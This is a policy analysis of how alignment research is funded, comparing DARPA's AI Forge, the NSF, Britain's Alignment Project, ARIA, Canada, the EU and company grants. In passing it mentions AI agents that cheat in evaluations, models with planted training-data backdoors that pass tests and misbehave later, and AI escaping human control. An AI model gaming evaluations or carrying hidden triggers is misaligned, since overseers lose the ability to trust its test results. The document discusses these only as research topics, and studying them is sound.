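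Only Harvard's theory project and a joint project by UCLA and Illinois were mainly about generative AI. The joint project was meant to check and enforce safety limits on what generative models produce. The NSF's summary of the UCLA project says it will align AI systems with human values and prevent "bias and discrimination". "Discrimination" was among the words the NSF searched for in 2025 when it chose which grants to end.

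Open Philanthropy and its partner, the Good Ventures foundation, helped fund the programme, but the NSF chose which proposals to support. An NSF programme officer and usually three to ten outside experts judged each proposal. The donors could watch the review, read the comments without the reviewers' names, and see the annual and final reports. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even unpaid. The donors had most of their influence before anyone applied, since the NSF wrote that the programme built on the three partners' joint goals.

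The second and last deadline was in January 2024, and the NSF has since archived the call. Some of the larger first-round projects could run until 2027. Alignment researchers can still apply to the NSF's general AI programmes, as the Cornell group did in 2025, but there they compete with researchers from every other area of AI.

### Who set the questions for AI Forge

AI Forge began as one sentence in the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for a programme led by DARPA, in collaboration with CAISI and the NSF, "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness".

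The organisers worked out the details at a workshop in January 2026. Eight leading AI companies attended, along with chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies and some other officials. According to DARPA's report *AI Forge*, they reached consensus on the 15 research challenges it sets out, five in each subject. DARPA plans to update the challenges every six months.

DARPA's account of the workshop does not mention any academics. DARPA consulted universities in June, after the challenges were ready, through a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026). Each university could send one response, which a senior administrator had to authorise, and DARPA would not read responses from individual professors. The University of Colorado Boulder's research office gathered information from people on campus for a single reply, according to the university's *NSF-DARPA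 Request for Information*.

In its request, DARPA asked universities to rank the three subjects by interest but not to suggest a fourth. It also asked whether they could handle classified work, and whether they had ever signed a subcontract with government terms within 30 days. DARPA warned them that it would share their answers with representatives of AI companies once the companies joined. Nearly 130 universities replied, which DARPA took as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand". The number of replies may only reflect that universities want money, since replying took little effort and did not commit them to anything.

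The DARPA office in charge is called the Information Processing Techniques Office, the same name as Licklider's. It has chosen the research questions itself and opened the competition to any American university, whereas Licklider let a few trusted laboratories choose their own.

### How a project wins an award

Riverside Research, a nonprofit, runs the competition. *About AI Forge*, a GovSignals page on the programme's contractor-run website, describes the steps. Riverside invites abstracts and passes them to a governing council, which picks some teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day and then chooses the winners. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university, and after 12 months the teams demonstrate their results to the council.

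GovSignals lists thirteen government sponsors, including the Army, Navy, Air Force and Cyber Command. All except the NSF and CAISI are defence or intelligence bodies. The site does not name the members of the council. Its answers to applicants mention a technical review, so experts may well advise the council. However, the site publishes no commitment like the NSF's promise of three to ten outside reviewers.

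The terms of the two programmes compare as follows:

| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Forge, first cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Largest award | $1.5 million | $1.5 million, with computing extra |
| Longest project | Four years | 12 months |
| Proposals per university | No limit | One |
| Length of proposal | 15 pages | Five pages |
| Lead researcher | No citizenship rule in the call | US citizen or permanent resident |
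| Who decides | NSF, after peer review | Governing council, after Pitch Day |

AI Forge pays much more per project each year than the NSF did. A project at the first cycle's cap gets $1.5 million for its only year, while the largest NSF projects averaged $375,000 a year. Later cycles could be more generous, since DARPA had mentioned projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more in its request. DARPA expects to make several awards a year. Seven awards at the first cycle's cap would total $10.5 million, about as much as the NSF announced for its first round.

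That much money is hard to spend well in 12 months. A professor who hires a doctoral student for an AI Forge project has to fund the student's later years from another source. The lead researcher must also give the project at least a fifth of their time. A group that already has staff and whose administration signs contracts quickly can start work in the first week, while one that has to recruit might lose half the year.

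Because each university can submit only one abstract, most of the competition within a large university takes place before DARPA sees anything. Berkeley has many people who could write a good proposal on interpretability, but it can send only one proposal on any subject. If two arrive, Riverside evaluates only the first that meets the rules. Each abstract needs a signed endorsement from the administration, and a research office will naturally back the one it thinks the council will like. A researcher with an unusual idea has to persuade their own university first or join another university's team, which does not count against the limit.

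There is also a good argument for this rule, because it gives the University of Central Arkansas and MIT the same number of chances, which Licklider's office never did, and keeps the number of abstracts low enough for the council to read them properly.

### Foreign researchers and open results

An assistant professor on an H-1B visa, the usual work visa for skilled foreigners, can be the technical lead of an AI Forge project but not its principal investigator or a co-investigator. Other foreign participants, including students, need approval before the Pitch Day stage. Even permanent residents, who can lead projects, must submit forms and identity documents. The NSF's call had no such rules. AI Forge's restrictions are likely to matter in AI because many young professors in the field were recently foreign students.

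AI Forge encourages teams to release their work under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change the code, or, with the government's approval, under a similarly permissive one. A Chinese student in Michigan may therefore need clearance to work on a program that anyone in China can download when it is finished. The initial projects have to be fundamental research, so they should not involve many secrets, though the government could reply that it is restricting access to unreleased models and to information about military users' needs.

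The AI Forge programme requires its projects to qualify as fundamental research, but they might not qualify by Stanford's standard, which rules out limits on foreign staff. Stanford is not among the 129 universities that GovSignals lists as participants, though it may have other reasons for staying out.

The list includes Harvard and all nine universities that first received the Compact, though none of the nine signed it. Being on the list does not show whether this history will affect their chances of an award.

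The first cycle had closed by late August 2026, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, and the programme's site showed no active projects. DARPA does not appear to have announced any awards by early December. The published challenges are therefore the best guide to what the programme will fund, but the council could still heavily favour some of them.

### Which alignment questions are covered

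Both programmes leave out parts of the subject:

| Question | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Has the system learned the goal that people intended? | Covered | Covered by the control strand |
| What happens inside a model, and does it cause what the model does? | Covered as one possible method | Covered by the interpretability strand |
| How can people supervise work that is too hard for them to check? | Not named | Named for AI-run science, and part of the control strand's aims |
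| Will the system behave in use as it did in tests? | Central | Covered |
| Can an attacker make the system misbehave? | Out of scope | A whole strand |
| Whose intentions should the system follow when people disagree? | Not named | Not named |

Interpretability gets much more attention in AI Forge. Many current methods show only that a feature of the input was correlated with a decision. DARPA wants to know which internal mechanisms caused the decision and how they will behave under stress. This would help researchers find out whether a model has learned a goal its developers did not intend. Another challenge is to explain, without access to the model's internals, failures that appear only after a long series of steps. Academics often lack this access when they study a company's model.

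DARPA also wants software that writes explanations automatically, because there are too few experts to study every system by hand. DARPA acknowledges that these explanations could be fluent but false, and lead people to trust a system too much. The last interpretability challenge is to check the work of AI systems that do science better than human experts, which is a form of scalable oversight.

DARPA defines the control strand as building AI systems that "reliably execute human intent". The strand aims to produce evidence that a model's behaviour is bounded, auditable and reliable today, and to prepare for keeping meaningful human control over more capable systems later. These aims are close to those of alignment research in general.

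The robustness strand covers attackers, which the NSF's programme left out. DARPA notes that a very small number of manipulated files in the training data can plant a hidden weakness in a model. It assumes that nobody can check all the data from the internet, and asks for models that stay safe anyway. Other challenges deal with attackers that are AI systems, groups of AI agents in which an enemy has taken over some members, and credible ways to measure robustness. Some of this should also help with alignment. A model with a planted weakness and a model with an unintended goal could both behave well in every test and badly later, so a method for detecting one might detect the other.

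The biggest gap in DARPA's 15 challenges is whose intentions an AI system should follow. DARPA writes throughout about operators, which makes sense for an army, where a commander needs to know that a machine will follow orders. But a system that faithfully carried out a harmful order would count as reliable. Researchers would struggle to find a challenge that suits work on when an AI system should refuse its operator, or how it should treat millions of users who want different things. The challenges also leave out the effects of chatbots on ordinary people, such as persuasion and emotional dependence.

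One DARPA robustness challenge concerns systems that keep learning while in use, which an enemy could gradually corrupt by feeding them bad data. DARPA starts from the position that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to make such systems secure. It may be right on a battlefield, where retraining can be too slow. But a researcher who suspects that these systems are too dangerous to use would have to look for another funder, even though a government most needs to hear such unwelcome answers before it buys the system.

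Other public money for alignment research comes from scattered programmes. DARPA, for example, has awarded $1.8 million to a team from the University of Maryland and New York University to develop benchmarks for the reliability of language models (University of Maryland, *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*). The team studies whether a model behaves consistently and withstands attack, a subject that overlaps with AI Forge. An applicant who loses one competition may therefore find another DARPA programme that funds similar work, but a programme with a different purpose is harder to find.

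### From "safety" to "super intelligence"

While planning AI Forge, the government was also removing the word "safety" from the names of the offices involved. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. It stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency. NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

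On 29 May 2026, three days before AI Forge began, NIST announced that the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations, was now called the NIST AI Consortium. Its goals now include promoting the use of American AI. Members did not have to reapply, but they did have to sign an amendment to their research agreement accepting the changes, so a university that had joined to work on safety could hardly stay without agreeing to the new goals.

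The consortium's work seems to have changed less than its name. Of its six task groups, one covers AI risk assessment, another covers evaluation methods, and a third, which NIST is restarting, covers chemical and biological security. A fourth will work with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks in language models, so that intelligence analysts can use these models with confidence. A year earlier, the NSF had listed misinformation among the subjects of the grants it was ending. The research in those grants was often about what people post online, while the work with IARPA is about errors in a model's output. Even so, a researcher could reasonably conclude that funding for the topic is safer when an intelligence agency wants the research.

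FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, so it is difficult to check how much the consortium changed.

Executive Order 14434, of 29 September 2026, directed agencies across the government to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. NSF now states on its AI funding page that it has invested in super intelligence research since the early 1960s. CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate.

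Alignment researchers have a particular reason to dislike the use of "superintelligence" for current AI. They already used the word to mean AI far more capable than people, and much of their disagreement is about whether methods that work on today's models will still work on such a system. If a grant announcement uses the word for a chatbot, readers will have to work out which problem the grant is meant to address. Anyone who counts safety research by searching grant abstracts will also have to allow for a change in vocabulary that researchers did not choose.

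NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the office's current duties, which focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The examples don't include an AI system escaping human control. Yet the same page features the office's research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, a classic alignment problem. According to NIST, the office's new guidance documents have "SI" in their titles but still deal with subjects such as how much help a model could give an attacker. This suggests that the names are a poor guide to the work, and that a university would do better to read what each programme will pay for.

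### Does security money fill a gap or narrow the field?

DARPA's AI Forge programme offers academics access to models and computing power. DARPA argues that companies neglect the problems on its list because solving them brings no immediate profit. In the launch statement, *AI Forge* (2026), programme manager Matthew Marge adds that some research is hard for companies or universities to do alone because it needs both the companies' huge models and the universities' patience.

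The argument is convincing for some of the challenges. Few companies would earn much from making sure that an AI agent never carries information from a secret network to an ordinary one, or from meeting the military's certification standards. The argument is weaker for other challenges. A company that sells AI agents to banks already has good reason to stop criminals from hijacking them, because it will lose customers if it fails.

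The companies helped choose the challenges. They know best what their own researchers are not working on, so their advice was useful, but they could also have asked the public to pay for research that they would otherwise have had to do themselves. DARPA tells companies that the programme lets them "leverage the brainpower of the nation's top university talent" and help shape how the government will verify AI systems. Companies have an interest in influencing the tests that their own products will have to pass. Open-source results reduce this concern because small competitors and critics can use them too.

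Security has also remained a reason to fund this research despite political change. The administration that removed "safety" from the institute's name also included interpretability and control in its Action Plan. Researchers who think these subjects are urgent may not care much what the government calls them, and many of the methods would be as useful in civilian settings such as hospitals as in military command centres.

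Little is known about which approach to alignment will work, which is an argument against such a short list of questions. Adam Russell, an NSF official who worked at DARPA and IARPA and helped set up what is now CAISSI, defended variety in an interview with Ruiz (2026), in *A New Model for Science Funding*. He said that the way living things respond to an unpredictable future is to try lots of things "rather than to narrow and optimize". Optimising can lead to fragility, he said, and it assumes that you know exactly what you want to build. Russell was explaining X-Labs, the NSF's new $1.5 billion initiative for large scientific bets, and was not criticising AI Forge. But his reasoning also applies to AI Forge, because its list of 15 challenges, agreed at a workshop, relies on the participants having known what mattered.

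DARPA's plan to revise the challenges every six months is a partial answer. It should keep the list up to date with new models, which a five-year plan could not do. But if the same companies and agencies revise the list, they are unlikely to notice what they all missed the first time. Frequent revision also makes the list less useful to a researcher whose idea needs three years of work, because the challenge could be removed after the researcher wins one award and before they can apply for the next.

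The NSF funds science in several ways besides AI Forge, including X-Labs, but no other programme now invites alignment researchers to propose their own questions. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems did so, within limits, but it has closed. The general AI programmes remain open, though their reviewers have no particular reason to favour safety.

How much AI Forge narrows the field will also depend on how many researchers change topic to win its funding. Myers's findings suggest that most applicants will already be working on something close to one of the challenges, and a single year's funding is a small incentive to switch. With only several awards a year, the programme will probably give more money to established groups in interpretability and robustness without changing what most other researchers work on. The risk of narrowing would be greater if AI Forge became the main source of federal money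 for alignment, because young researchers would then choose their first topics from its list of challenges.

The goal of adoption is a more immediate concern. The NSF said it would consider its programme a success if developers could explain why their systems were safe to deploy and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. DARPA hypothesises that AI Forge's research will speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. It also wants decision-makers to have "justified confidence" in the systems they use, which allows for negative findings. But if a team found that a whole class of AI agents was too unpredictable for military use, the finding could save lives and would also slow adoption. The team would present it to a council chosen by a programme intended to speed adoption, perhaps six months before asking the same council for another award.

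Section 203, the purpose test that Congress imposed in 1969, put thousands of existing projects at risk. AI Forge states its purpose before anyone applies, so a researcher who dislikes it can stay away without losing a grant. AI Forge's test is also looser in one respect, since "national security" covers far more than a military function, and a capable writer could connect most interpretability research to one of the challenges. But applicants have to make that connection themselves, in a document their university endorses, whereas in 1969 Pentagon staff usually wrote the justification. The NSF's role has changed even more. After Section 203, it set aside money for research the military had dropped. It is now one of AI Forge's sponsors, so a researcher who wants nothing to do with defence has to look to a different part of the NSF or to another funder.

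## Public funding of alignment research in Britain, Canada and the European Union

Britain's Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute opened in July 2025, took applications from universities, nonprofits and companies in any country and had no nationality rule, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The American program AI Forge does not let a professor on a work visa lead a project. Comparing the two countries helps to separate problems with public funding in general from problems specific to the American system, because American politics can't fully explain any drawback that British grants also have.

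### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), but the Alignment Project has both public and private funders. Its funding began at £15 million and had reached £27 million by February 2026. The public contributors listed on the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page include the AI safety institutes of Canada and Australia, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which runs Britain's research councils, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a newer body modelled on DARPA. Private contributors include Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and foundations such as Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI's share is £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

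Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to demand the unreleased models it tests and relies on the companies' goodwill. OpenAI and Anthropic help pay for the institute's grants and also build models it needs access to. That is awkward for an official deciding whether to fund research that might embarrass either company, although nothing suggests it has affected an award.

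### Two questions instead of fifteen

The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* defines the programme's scope by asking how to stop AI systems from doing things that endanger "our collective security" even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try in the first place. The agenda includes information theory, cryptography, complexity theory, cognitive science and benchmark design, according to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*. Some of these fields are closer to alignment than they sound. Complexity theorists, for example, study how a weak checker can verify the work of a much stronger prover, which is much like the problem of supervising an AI system that is cleverer than its supervisor.

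The institute told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiment and would consider work on governance. It also invited applications from people new to the subject. DARPA's 15 challenges for AI Forge give newcomers much less freedom.

British ministers share DARPA's interest in AI adoption. When the government announced the first awards, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said alignment research tackled that barrier. A British team with an unwelcome finding would therefore face much the same tension as one funded by AI Forge, so the tension does not depend on American politics.

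### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Applicants to the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project first submitted an expression of interest, with up to 500 words to describe the problem and their solution. The institute's researchers, called Research Sponsors, judged the eligible applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the team's ability to deliver. The timetable in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave the sponsors a week to do this. More than 800 applications arrived, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and 101 reached the next stage.

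Each shortlisted team then worked for several weeks with a sponsor, who advised on the project's aims, methods and budget. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the decisions. Each funder could also score proposals by its own criteria. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that sixty projects won grants.

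The panel was independent of the sponsors, but it saw only about one application in eight. Government researchers had rejected most of the rest based on a few short statements. They know the subject well, and 800 full peer reviews would have taken months. Still, an idea the institute's staff found unpromising was unlikely to reach anyone who might disagree. The coaching could also steer a project, since few applicants will argue with a sponsor who suggests a different method three weeks before the deadline.

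The programme's advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, whose nonprofit LawZero won one of the grants, and Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The institute says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards. Advising a programme is also different from choosing its projects, and senior advisers with no such ties would be hard to find in a field this small. The institute could resolve most doubts about conflicts of interest by publishing which advisers stayed out of which decisions.

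If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, each received £450,000 on average. LawZero is building a system it calls Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive.

At Yale and MIT, Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI. They study, among other things, what an AI system should remember and what its designers should make it forget, which nobody can choose for a person. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but researchers cannot easily predict which of many possible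 solutions a training run will reach. Silverstein and Ganguli are testing a method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, hoping to steer training towards safer results.

The economists, at least, would probably have struggled to get onto DARPA's list. All three projects also involve basic questions that a company might put off when under pressure to release its next model.

The government promised a second round for summer 2026. By August, however, the institute was saying on its website, without giving a reason, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. A group that had spent the spring preparing an alignment proposal had nowhere to send it. This is much less harmful than losing a grant halfway through, but it shows that academics can't rely on British priorities to last either.

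### What British grantees sign

DSIT has published a sample agreement for the grants it funds itself. The other funders may use different terms. DSIT's signed agreements may also differ slightly from the sample, because the sample still has a drafter's query in the margin.

The publication terms are fairly generous. They do not require officials to approve a paper before it appears, and they let researchers charge publishing costs to the grant. Researchers own their intellectual property, although the government gets a free, permanent licence to use it. They may not spend the grant on lobbying, but they may use it to give evidence to Parliament or offer ministers independent advice. In this respect, British researchers have more freedom than the staff of a university centre would have had under the Compact's neutrality rule.

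The institute was vaguer in August 2025, when applicants asked about publication. It said that any limits would depend on the funder and the project, and that applicants should check before releasing results. The sample also treats information the parties develop during the project as confidential, and a grantee needs permission to disclose whatever "belongs" to DSIT. Since grantees own their results, this probably matters only when they work closely with the institute's staff and it is unclear whose finding something was.

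Grantees have less freedom over how they do the work. They may not change the project, but DSIT may change its scope or the size of the grant with reasonable notice. DSIT reviews progress every month and normally pays in arrears. It can also refuse to let grantees accept money for the project from another funder. The institute recommends four to six months for projects it funds directly, while AI Forge allows 12. For the programme as a whole, the institute recommends six months to two years.

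Either side can end the agreement without giving a reason, known as termination for convenience, on 30 working days' notice (about six weeks). The standard notice period was apparently three months, because the covering letter replaces that figure with 30 working days. DSIT accepts no liability for the cost of dismissing staff. Its termination clause is in one way harsher than the White House's 2026 proposal, because it requires no judgement about priorities or the national interest.

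Another clause lets DSIT suspend a grant, end it or demand the money back if any employee of the recipient "brings the Authority into disrepute". The recipient is normally a whole university, so an alignment group could in theory lose its grant over something that a historian at the same university had written about DSIT. If DSIT thinks the problem can be fixed, it must first give the university a chance to fix it. It would be unwise for an official to use the clause this way, but a university lawyer might think of it when reading a draft paper that criticised the institute's own tests.

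British officials have much the same formal power to end grants as American officials, but Britain has had nothing like the American terminations of 2025. This power seems to be common in government funding, though using it to remove whole subjects is a recent American practice. British researchers are relying on officials' restraint, much as ARPA's favoured laboratories did in the 1960s.

### Safeguarded AI and its change of course

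David Dalrymple, usually known as davidad, set the agenda at ARIA with his idea of making AI safe by mathematical proof. He became director of its Safeguarded AI programme, which had £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* overview.

For a power grid, for example, engineers would write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what must never happen to it. An AI system would then propose a way to run the grid, along with a proof that the proposal met the specification, and a simpler program would check the proof. People would have to trust the model, the specification and the checker, but not the AI system. Trusting these is easier for a grid than for a chatbot because engineers can define a blackout, but nobody has a formal definition of bad advice.

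Part of the programme built a language and software for writing such models and checking the proofs. ARIA also funded six teams from fields such as economics, law and philosophy to study how the specifications could reflect society's values. Neither American programme covered the closely related question of whose intentions an AI system should follow when people disagree.

The largest planned award was £18 million for a single organisation to carry out the machine learning. In its call for expressions of interest, ARIA made the money conditional on "highly robust governance mechanisms" that would keep the organisation's decisions in line with the interests of humanity. Like the Compact, this condition applied to an entire organisation, but it addressed the dangers of the research itself. It was a reasonable requirement for an organisation that might develop powerful AI with public money.

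ARIA never awarded the £18 million. Late in 2025 it cancelled this part of the programme "as part of a strategic pivot" (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI* funding page) and put more effort into the mathematical tools. In an interview published that November (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple gave two reasons for the programme's turn to uses such as protecting critical computer systems. He now expected AI to change society sooner, so the programme had to be useful sooner, and researchers get feedback faster in information technology than in most other fields.

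Dalrymple has since handed over the programme. A later update, also titled ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, indicates that it will probably begin with cybersecurity and microelectronics. The new plan, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, starts from the observation that AI agents can write software far faster than anyone can verify it. Solving this problem would help with safety, but a researcher who joined to work on containing very advanced AI might feel that the programme's focus had changed.

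There is a good case for ARIA's decision not to go ahead with the £18 million award. AI had changed a great deal since the original plan, and a committee might have made the award because it had already promised it. The decision hurt the teams that had designed an organisation to fit the call. Since it appears to have been ARIA's own decision, it also shows that a research agenda can change sharply without political interference. George Heilmeier's arrival at DARPA in 1975 caused a similar change at the American AI laboratories.

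### Does the Haldane principle apply?

British academics who fear political interference usually appeal to the Haldane principle, that researchers and not ministers should choose which projects to fund. It is named after Lord Haldane, who chaired a committee on the machinery of government in 1918. The committee itself proposed that departments supervise the research they needed for their own work, and that a body independent of them oversee research of general use. The historian David Edgerton has argued that politicians largely invented the principle in its modern form in the 1960s.

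The Haldane principle has been law in a limited form since 2017. The Higher Education and Research Act requires ministers to have regard to it when they fund or direct UKRI. The act defines it as the idea that the best way to decide on a research proposal is to evaluate its quality and likely impact, for instance by peer review. Ministers may still decide how much money goes to broad areas such as AI. The principle also does not protect a field from other scientists. The Lighthill report condemned much of AI in 1973, and the research council that commissioned it was the kind of body that Haldane's admirers wanted.

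ARIA is outside UKRI, so the duty in the 2017 act doesn't cover its programmes. Instead, the law that created ARIA allows ministers to give it directions only on grounds of national security and prevents them from abolishing it in its first ten years. This meets the half of the principle that keeps politicians out of choosing projects, but not the half that leaves the choice to other researchers, because a programme director's judgement can outweigh theirs.

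The AI Security Institute has less protection than ARIA. It is part of DSIT, a department that answers to a minister, and DSIT pays its grants under the Science and Technology Act 1965, which gives a general power to support research. UKRI's duty does not cover these grants, even though UKRI contributes to the Alignment Project. In Haldane's terms, this is research that a department wants for its own work. The panel of outside experts brings the selection closer to the modern Haldane principle, but the institute chose to use the panel and could drop it for the next programme. There is no sign that a minister has picked or blocked a project.

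### Canada

Canada's arrangement is closer to the original Haldane report than anything in Britain. Its AI safety institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and it divides research into two streams. In one, the National Research Council of Canada, a government research organisation, works on the government's priorities. In the other, academics propose projects to CIFAR, a charity that also helps run the national AI strategy. Two academics, the legal scholar Catherine Régis and the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot, were appointed to direct CIFAR's programme, so ministers do not directly choose its projects.

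Using a charity, CIFAR, as an intermediary makes it harder for officials to stop a single project they dislike, because they have to go through CIFAR to do it. It gives no protection if the government dislikes the whole programme, since CIFAR could not easily replace the money. The budget is also small, at C$10 million a year for both streams and everything else the institute does.

Canada spends part of this money through a British programme, the Alignment Project. The Canadian institute promised the project up to $1 million through CIFAR, but only for Canadian research, so British teams could not compete for it. This preference is milder than AI Forge's citizenship rule because it depends on where the research takes place, so a foreign professor in Toronto can benefit.

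### The European Union's civil rule

The European Union's main research programme, Horizon Europe, has a relevance test that is nearly the reverse of the Mansfield Amendment's. The 2021 regulation governing the programme requires most of its research to focus exclusively on civil applications. A separate European Defence Fund pays for military research. The requirement applies to a project's purpose, so a team may develop a technology that an army could also use, provided that its own aims are civil.

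Much alignment research could pass either test if the researcher changed the opening example in the proposal. The European rule mostly excludes work designed for military users, such as AI Forge's challenge on moving information between classified and unclassified networks. A researcher who objects to military funding can apply to Horizon Europe without asking how the sponsor intends to use the results.

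The rule separating civil from military research has been under pressure since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In a January 2024 white paper, the European Commission set out three options: keep the separation, drop it in parts of the next programme, or create a new fund for technology with both civil and military uses. In July 2025 it proposed a successor programme for 2028 to 2034 with more scope to fund such technology.

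The case for relaxing the rule is that the same AI research often serves both civil and military purposes, so running separate programmes wastes money and slows Europe's defences. Universities worry about the conditions attached to defence work, including security checks, limits on foreign partners and secrecy about results. AI Forge's rules on foreign participants give them some reason to worry. Relaxing the rule would change little if it only allowed a robustness project to mention a military use, but it could change a lot if defence ministries helped choose the projects.

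Horizon Europe funds safety as part of "trustworthy" AI, a term that also covers fairness and privacy, and has no programme devoted to alignment. Its best-known safety project is the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, a network of universities, institutes and companies that started in 2022. The network studies guarantees of robustness, ways to train models jointly while keeping data private, and human oversight of automated decisions. Because fairness and robustness researchers in Europe can apply under the same heading, fairness research is less at risk of losing funding there than in the United States.

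Officials in Brussels and the member states agree on the topics of most Horizon Europe calls, and outside experts then score the proposals for excellence, impact and the quality of the plan. The European Research Council, which is also part of Horizon Europe, sets no topics. Its panels of scientists choose among whatever researchers propose, for grants of up to five years. These terms would suit an alignment theorist very well, though they would compete with the rest of computer science. The grant can also move with its holder to another university, whereas DSIT's agreement for the Alignment Project ends if the lead researcher changes employer.

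British researchers can apply to nearly all of Horizon Europe and Canadians to a large part of it, so someone who missed the Alignment Project's only round still has somewhere to go. The main terms of the four programmes are these:

| Programme | Who selects | Stated purpose | Publication | How funding can end early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (DSIT's grants) | Institute staff shortlist, a separate panel assesses, a board decides | Reduce risks from misaligned AI | No general approval rule, but limits possible case by case | Either side, on 30 working days' notice |
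| Safeguarded AI | Programme director and ARIA | Use AI to model systems and prove them safe | ARIA plans to make the tools open | ARIA can redirect the programme, as it did in 2025 |
| Canada's institute, academic stream | CIFAR | Understand and reduce the risks of AI | Set in each award | Set in each award |
| Horizon Europe | Outside experts score, EU bodies award | Depends on the call, but civil | Open access to papers, with exceptions such as security | Listed grounds, such as a serious breach |

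## Company and foundation money, and what protects independence

AI safety researchers who refuse or lose government money usually turn to AI companies or foundations. Those funders also attach conditions, so a fair assessment of a government grant compares it with what they offer.

### What companies ask for

An AI company can offer researchers things that no other funder has, such as an unreleased model or records of how people use its models, and it can also withdraw them. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), for safety researchers who wanted to try forthcoming models, let the company read their prompts and made access "subject to change, interruption, and cancellation". A researcher who loses a grant can look for another funder, but only the company can supply its unreleased model.

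Free use of released models usually has a time limit. Credits from OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program* expire after a year, and the company doesn't extend or renew them. Safety researchers must also follow the same usage rules as other users. OpenAI includes a note for researchers who have received a warning, presumably because research on making a model misbehave looks a lot like misuse.

In August 2026, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 places in a scheme that gives academics in any field a year's free access to ChatGPT, according to the University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). OpenAI has since changed what new grants include, but earlier recipients keep their original terms, according to its help page, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. In that respect, OpenAI treated existing recipients better than US agencies did when they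 ended existing grants because agency priorities had changed.

OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* welcomes papers about weaknesses in its models, but the company may "take appropriate actions to protect our users" when papers deal with security or misuse. That wording is vague, and a lot of safety research is about misuse. OpenAI's cash grants can have stricter terms. Under the *Cybersecurity Grant Program Terms*, recipients may spend the money only on the approved project, must disclose related earlier research, and must cover the company's losses if their work infringes someone else's rights.

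Companies have the most control over research they conduct jointly with academics. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a joint study of how Meta's platforms affected the 2020 US election. Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the study's outside observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". The editors and reviewers did not know that Meta also ran 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study. Technology companies generally require their scientists to get permission before publishing, so a paper with company co-authors may have to wait for the company's review even if the academics have signed no agreement.

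Companies have also cut off whole fields of research from their data. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many social media researchers relied on, and X told some academics to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. Bak-Coleman and colleagues still think collaboration is worth keeping, because it gives academics data they couldn't otherwise get and brings their ideas into products. The case is at least as strong for AI safety, since outsiders cannot test an unreleased model without the company's help.

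### A few foundations with similar views

The main weakness of foundation money is that so much of it comes from one source. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published by Coefficient Giving, acknowledges that the organization and its main donor provide "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money. It also admits that the organization was slow to act on its view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable. On current estimates, Coefficient Giving will provide more than half of the field's total for 2026, so if it stopped, the other funders would have to more than double their giving to replace it.

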